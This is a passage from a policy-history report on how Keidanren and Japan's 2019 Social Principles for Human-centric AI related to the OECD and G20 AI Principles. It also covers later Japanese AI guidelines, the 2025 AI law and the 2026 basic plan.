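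Keidanren put more weight on removing rules in its September 2025 requests for regulatory reform. It argued that Japan needs new technology to make up for its shrinking workforce, so regulation must not get in the way of innovation. In January 2026 it took one of these requests to a government working group. Under Japanese law, only lawyers may do legal work for payment, and the justice ministry had warned that an AI service might break this rule if it rewrote a contract in light of the negotiations behind it. *生成AI等を用いたリーガルテックサービスの普及促進について* (2026), Keidanren's slides for the meeting, asked the government to allow such services. One company estimated that they would save at least half of the 8,000 hours its legal department spent each year checking contracts.

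In return, Keidanren suggested that the government could require companies to have people able to judge the AI's output properly, or require lawyers to supervise the service's development. The federation therefore accepts binding rules when they allow wider use of AI. It also wanted a member of the company's legal staff to make the final check on each contract. In 2019 Kitano had argued against insisting on a human role where a system's quality is guaranteed. Contracts may be different because, according to Keidanren's slides, general-purpose AI can give a convincing but wrong answer, and how it reached that answer is often unclear.

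In the same slides, Keidanren based its general position on its 2023 strategy and a long-term plan from December 2024. It again called "human-centric AI" a principle, without naming the Social Principles. Later in 2026, it wrote about AI mainly as a field for investment. Keidanren's *Annual Report 2026* groups AI with semiconductors and robots as areas where the government and companies should invest more. In a science and technology strategy published in May 2026, Keidanren asked for research spending to reach 5 per cent of GDP by 2040. It also said that Japan would need philosophy to address the questions AI agents and robots raise about people's relationship with technology.

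## The route to the OECD and G20 Osaka, and later Japanese rules

The Japanese government wanted the Social Principles partly for use abroad, and it had a good opportunity in 2019. On 22 May, less than two months after Japan's ministers adopted the text, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI (the OECD AI Principles). In June the G20, with Japan as host, endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which were drawn from the OECD's. If the Japanese texts helped to shape these two sets of principles, Keidanren's ideas may have spread well beyond Japan.

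### What the drafters hoped to achieve abroad

Kitano doubted that the Review Council's official task, writing principles for the G7 and OECD, would be enough. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the first meeting, he said that companies such as Google and Amazon never mentioned the OECD when he talked to them. He said they made their own rules, and the rivals they worried about were Chinese. He thought the members would not have done their job if they only delivered a text to the OECD. But he accepted that states needed a framework of their own, and suggested learning from the UN's climate panel and climate conferences.

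Other members expected more from diplomacy. Ohya saw the EU as the main competitor in writing international rules, because its many member countries gave it many votes. Kanai said Western groups working on AI ethics wanted a partner in Asia but could not operate freely in China. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, had told him Japan was neutral and well placed. Takeda wanted a very simple message, ready by about 2019, that might hold the leading countries back long enough for Japan to catch up.

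By February 2019 the coming G20 summit was affecting the draft. The secretariat had replaced a reference to international cooperation with a vaguer one to international "arrangements". According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, Kitano suggested restoring the original wording because the government might use the G20 to call for real cooperation between countries.

### The channels

The best-documented channel is AIGO, the expert group that did preparatory work for the OECD AI Principles. Sudoh and Hirano both sat on it. On 28 February an official told the Council that AIGO had held its third and fourth meetings in January and February, and that the two men had reported on the Japanese principles there. The minutes do not record what the experts did with those reports, or any changes they made to their text as a result.

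Sudoh also had earlier work to draw on, since he chaired the communications ministry's AI council. In 2016 the communications minister had presented eight draft principles for AI developers to the other G7 ministers in Takamatsu. In July 2017 the ministry followed these with draft guidelines containing nine principles: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. It presented the guidelines to the G7 and at an OECD conference. In September 2017 the G7 ministers agreed on a vision of "human-centric AI", the phrase from which the Review Council later took its name.

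The ministry told the Review Council that its 2016 proposal had started the G7's discussion of AI. This is the ministry's own account, but the dates fit, and the OECD began work towards a recommendation only in November 2017. If Japan influenced the OECD's agenda, it probably did so mainly through this earlier work. Keidanren's task force did not yet exist, so it cannot have contributed.

Japan and Canada were jointly responsible for the discussion of accountability at a G7 conference in Canada in December 2018, according to the *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) by the communications ministry's AI council, the Conference toward AI Network Society.

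Council members also spoke at UNESCO. Takeda presented the draft at its forum on AI in Africa, held in Morocco in December 2018, and reduced the seven principles to three: everyone should have an equal chance to learn about AI, companies should compete fairly under international rules, and as a result people everywhere should be able to live creatively alongside AI. He said he preferred "human-oriented" to "human-centered", because some people blamed putting humans at the centre for environmental damage. He reported a warm response and said UNESCO wanted to publish his remarks on its website. In March 2019 Sudoh, a foreign ministry politician and an NEC executive were due to speak at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. UNESCO did not adopt its own recommendation on AI ethics until November 2021, so these speeches are weak evidence of influence on the OECD or the G20.

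Keidanren's own channel was the B20, the business forum that sends recommendations to the G20. Keidanren led the B20's work in 2019. The International Organisation of Employers' page *B20 Tokyo Summit* (2019) lists the areas covered as digital transformation, trade and investment, the future of work, healthcare, and energy and the environment, with no separate area for AI. Keidanren's *B20 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations* (2019) are titled "Society 5.0 for SDGs", after the federation's slogan, and their digital chapter starts with data policy and then turns to cybersecurity. Nakanishi presented the recommendations to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe at the summit in March.

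The business forums' earlier statements on AI mostly concerned regulation. According to Keidanren's annual report, its previous chairman, Sakakibara, signed the declaration of the B7, the G7's business forum, in April 2018. A month later an official summarised the forums' positions for the Review Council. The B7 wanted meaningful engagement with business and solid evidence before governments regulated AI, and the B20 was concerned about holding back innovation. Both positions were about when governments should make rules, so they would have given AIGO little help in choosing principles.

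Keidanren could also have used Business at OECD, the official body through which business federations advise the OECD, to contribute to the OECD AI Principles. But neither Kitano nor the officials mentioned it when they discussed international work at the Review Council's first meeting and at the Council's meeting of 28 February. Keidanren's annual report names the B7 and B20 as forums where it presents the views of Japanese business. These records do not show that Keidanren contributed through Business at OECD.

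### What the dates allow

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | AIGO begins its meetings |
| 15 January 2019 | Japan opens the draft Social Principles to public comment |
| Early February | AIGO meets for the last time |
| 19 February | Keidanren publishes its AI Utilization Strategy |
| 15 March | The B20 publishes its recommendations in Tokyo |
| 29 March | The government adopts the Social Principles |
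| 22 May | The OECD adopts its recommendation |
| 8–9 June | G20 trade and digital ministers meet in Tsukuba and agree on the G20 AI Principles |
| 28–29 June | G20 leaders meet in Osaka |

AIGO's experts could have used the Japanese draft, which was public during their last two meetings, but not the adopted text, Keidanren's published strategy or the B20's recommendations, which all came later. After AIGO finished, governments, including Japan's, still had to agree on the recommendation, so Japanese officials had another chance to ask for changes. The dates do not show whether they did.

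Keidanren's ideas could also have reached AIGO before 19 February, because Sudoh had been hearing them from Kitano since May 2018. The clearest sign of this would be the term "AI-Ready", which passed from the task force into the Japanese draft, but neither the OECD AI Principles nor the G20 AI Principles use it.

### How far the contents match

The first part of the OECD's recommendation contains five principles for everyone who develops or runs AI, and the second contains five recommendations to governments. The G20 repeated the OECD's wording almost exactly, but said it "supports" the principles and only "takes note of" the recommendations.

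| Social Principles | OECD AI Principles and G20 AI Principles | EU expert guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centric | A principle on human-centred values and fairness | Human agency and oversight |
| Education and literacy | A recommendation to governments on skills and jobs | No separate requirement |
| Privacy protection | Included in human-centred values | Privacy and data governance |
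| Security | A principle on robustness, security and safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| Fair competition | A brief mention in a recommendation on policy | No separate requirement |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | Spread over three principles | Three separate requirements |
| Innovation | Recommendations on research and policy | No separate requirement |

The closest matches are on subjects that nearly everyone was writing about, so they are weak evidence that anyone copied Japan. The communications ministry had listed transparency, security, privacy and accountability in 2017, and the engineering association IEEE and the EU's experts covered much the same subjects.

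The principles on education, fair competition and innovation are a better test of Japan's influence because they were more distinctive. The EU's draft had no principle on competition or innovation, and the Council's secretariat judged its treatment of education less specific than Japan's. The OECD covers education and innovation in its recommendations to governments rather than its principles. It asks governments to invest in research and help people gain skills, which it would have had good reason to do without any Japanese proposal. On competition, it asks only that governments adapt their rules to encourage "innovation and competition", and it has no equivalent to the Japanese principle against exploiting a dominant position in AI. The G20 only took note of the recommendations, so the most distinctive Japanese subjects had less weight at the summit Japan hosted than in Japan's own text.

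The international texts include one safeguard, on human intervention, that the Japanese drafters had rejected. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 recommend safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" where these suit the context, and the G20 kept the phrase. Japan therefore helped to promote a safeguard very close to the one Kitano had argued against four months earlier.

The OECD's online database matches the Cabinet Office's policy to seven of the OECD's ten principles and recommendations. This match was made after both texts existed, so it shows that they are compatible, not that one came from the other. According to the same entry, the Council's consultation aimed to find principles that suited Japanese society by referring to work from around the world. This describes ideas coming into Japan as much as going out.

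### What Japan gained as host

Japan's influence is much clearer in how the G20 presented its work. The G20 (2019) ministerial statement supports the idea of a "human-centered future society", which it says Japan promotes as Society 5.0. The ministers also took note of the B20's recommendations, by title, as a voice of the business sector. They added that countries had different views on the proposals, so they acknowledged the recommendations without endorsing them.

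Abe's own priority for the summit was data. The Japan Journal reported that he wanted people to remember Osaka as the start of worldwide data governance, and he launched talks called the "Osaka Track" for this purpose. Keidanren had also wanted data to flow freely across borders. If the federation gained something specific from Japan's presidency, it was more likely on data than on AI principles.

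Hosting the G20 still mattered for AI because the G20's endorsement brought in China and India, which were not among the 36 member countries and six partners that supported the OECD's recommendation. In Osaka the leaders of the United States and China welcomed the same set of principles, as Takeda had hoped in 2018. Japan achieved this by getting the G20 to adopt the OECD's text, and might have failed if it had insisted on its own.

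### From principles to guidelines

The Social Principles had a more direct effect inside Japan. In August 2019 the communications ministry's AI council published guidelines on using AI, which companies could consult when writing their own principles. Its overview places the guidelines below the Social Principles, as practical guidance.

These guidelines restored two points that the Council's members had left out in February: human intervention and the protection of trade secrets. For self-driving cars, for example, the Conference toward AI Network Society advised companies to share the conditions for switching control from the AI to a person. In a note on transparency, the ministry's experts wrote that companies do not have to disclose their algorithms, source code or training data, and that anyone interpreting the principle should take trade secrets into account.

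In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries published the AI business guidelines, which replaced their separate guidance. The guidelines are based on the Social Principles, according to 飯野, and officials added material from the OECD, the EU, UNESCO, the United States and the G7. They keep the three values of the 2019 text and expand its seven principles to ten, mainly by adding safety and separating fairness, transparency and accountability.

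Fair competition and innovation are still among the ten, but they are grouped with subjects on which companies are expected to work with the rest of society. This is sensible, because a single company can check its own system for bias but cannot keep a whole market competitive. As a result, individual companies have relatively little to do under two of the principles Japan had hoped to promote as its own. On fairness, the guidelines advise companies to consider having a person make a judgment at suitable points, so that the AI does not decide alone. For instance, a company that uses AI to sort job applications might have a recruiter review the rejections.

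### The law, the expert panel and the current plan

Parliament passed Japan's AI law on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September. The law requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, and allows the government to investigate cases where AI harms people's rights and to advise the companies involved. It also created a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister and including every minister, and required the government to write a basic plan and guidance on the proper use of AI. The Cabinet Office's slides from July 2026 describe the guidance as a way to encourage voluntary action in line with international norms.

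An expert panel discussed drafts of the plan and the guidance on 4 November 2025. Five of its 16 members had sat on the council that drafted the Social Principles: Matsuo, now the chair, Kitano, Naganuma, Fukuoka and Ema. The Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting lists Kitano for Sony Group and Naganuma for NEC, and no one for Keidanren. Kitano talked mainly about AI in scientific research, where he expected the leading country to take most of the gains. He also said that Japan should rely on its strengths in robotics and supply chains, because it could not match other countries' money and scale online.

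Naganuma's remarks were closer to Keidanren's published positions. She preferred technical safety measures to regulation where they could reduce the risk, and wanted simple guidance that matched international rules because Japan-only duties would raise companies' costs. Atsushi Okada, a lawyer, also wanted consistency, pointing out that the draft guidance differed from the 2024 business guidelines for no clear reason. Okada also questioned whether the draft should treat fairness and safety as one item.

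The government adopted the guidance on 19 December 2025. Its ten elements, which list fairness and safety separately, cover the same subjects as the ten in the 2024 guidelines. Japan's official guidance therefore still covers all seven subjects of the Social Principles, including fair competition, AI literacy and innovation. Comments by Okada, who had not been a member of the earlier council, help explain the match with the 2024 list.

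The basic plan has moved further from the Social Principles and closer to the argument about winning. The government adopted its first plan in December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026, and intends to revise the plan every year for now. Officials still promise "human-centric AI", and the plan says that people should remain responsible for decisions. But its main aim is to spread the use of AI across the economy, especially AI built for particular industries and AI that controls robots and vehicles. The government's reason is that Japan's strength lies in its workplaces, as Keidanren argued in 2019.

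The government was already familiar with this argument in 2026. Ataka and others had made similar points at the Review Council's first meeting, and the economy ministry was already funding AI for robots. The old dispute over language had also returned at the November meeting, when Yuko Harayama, who runs a centre in Tokyo supporting international AI experts, warned that phrases such as *kachisuji*, a "path to winning", made Japan look like a country trying to catch up. Kitano had used the same word when he presented Keidanren's strategy in 2019, and it is still in the government's summary of the July 2026 plan.
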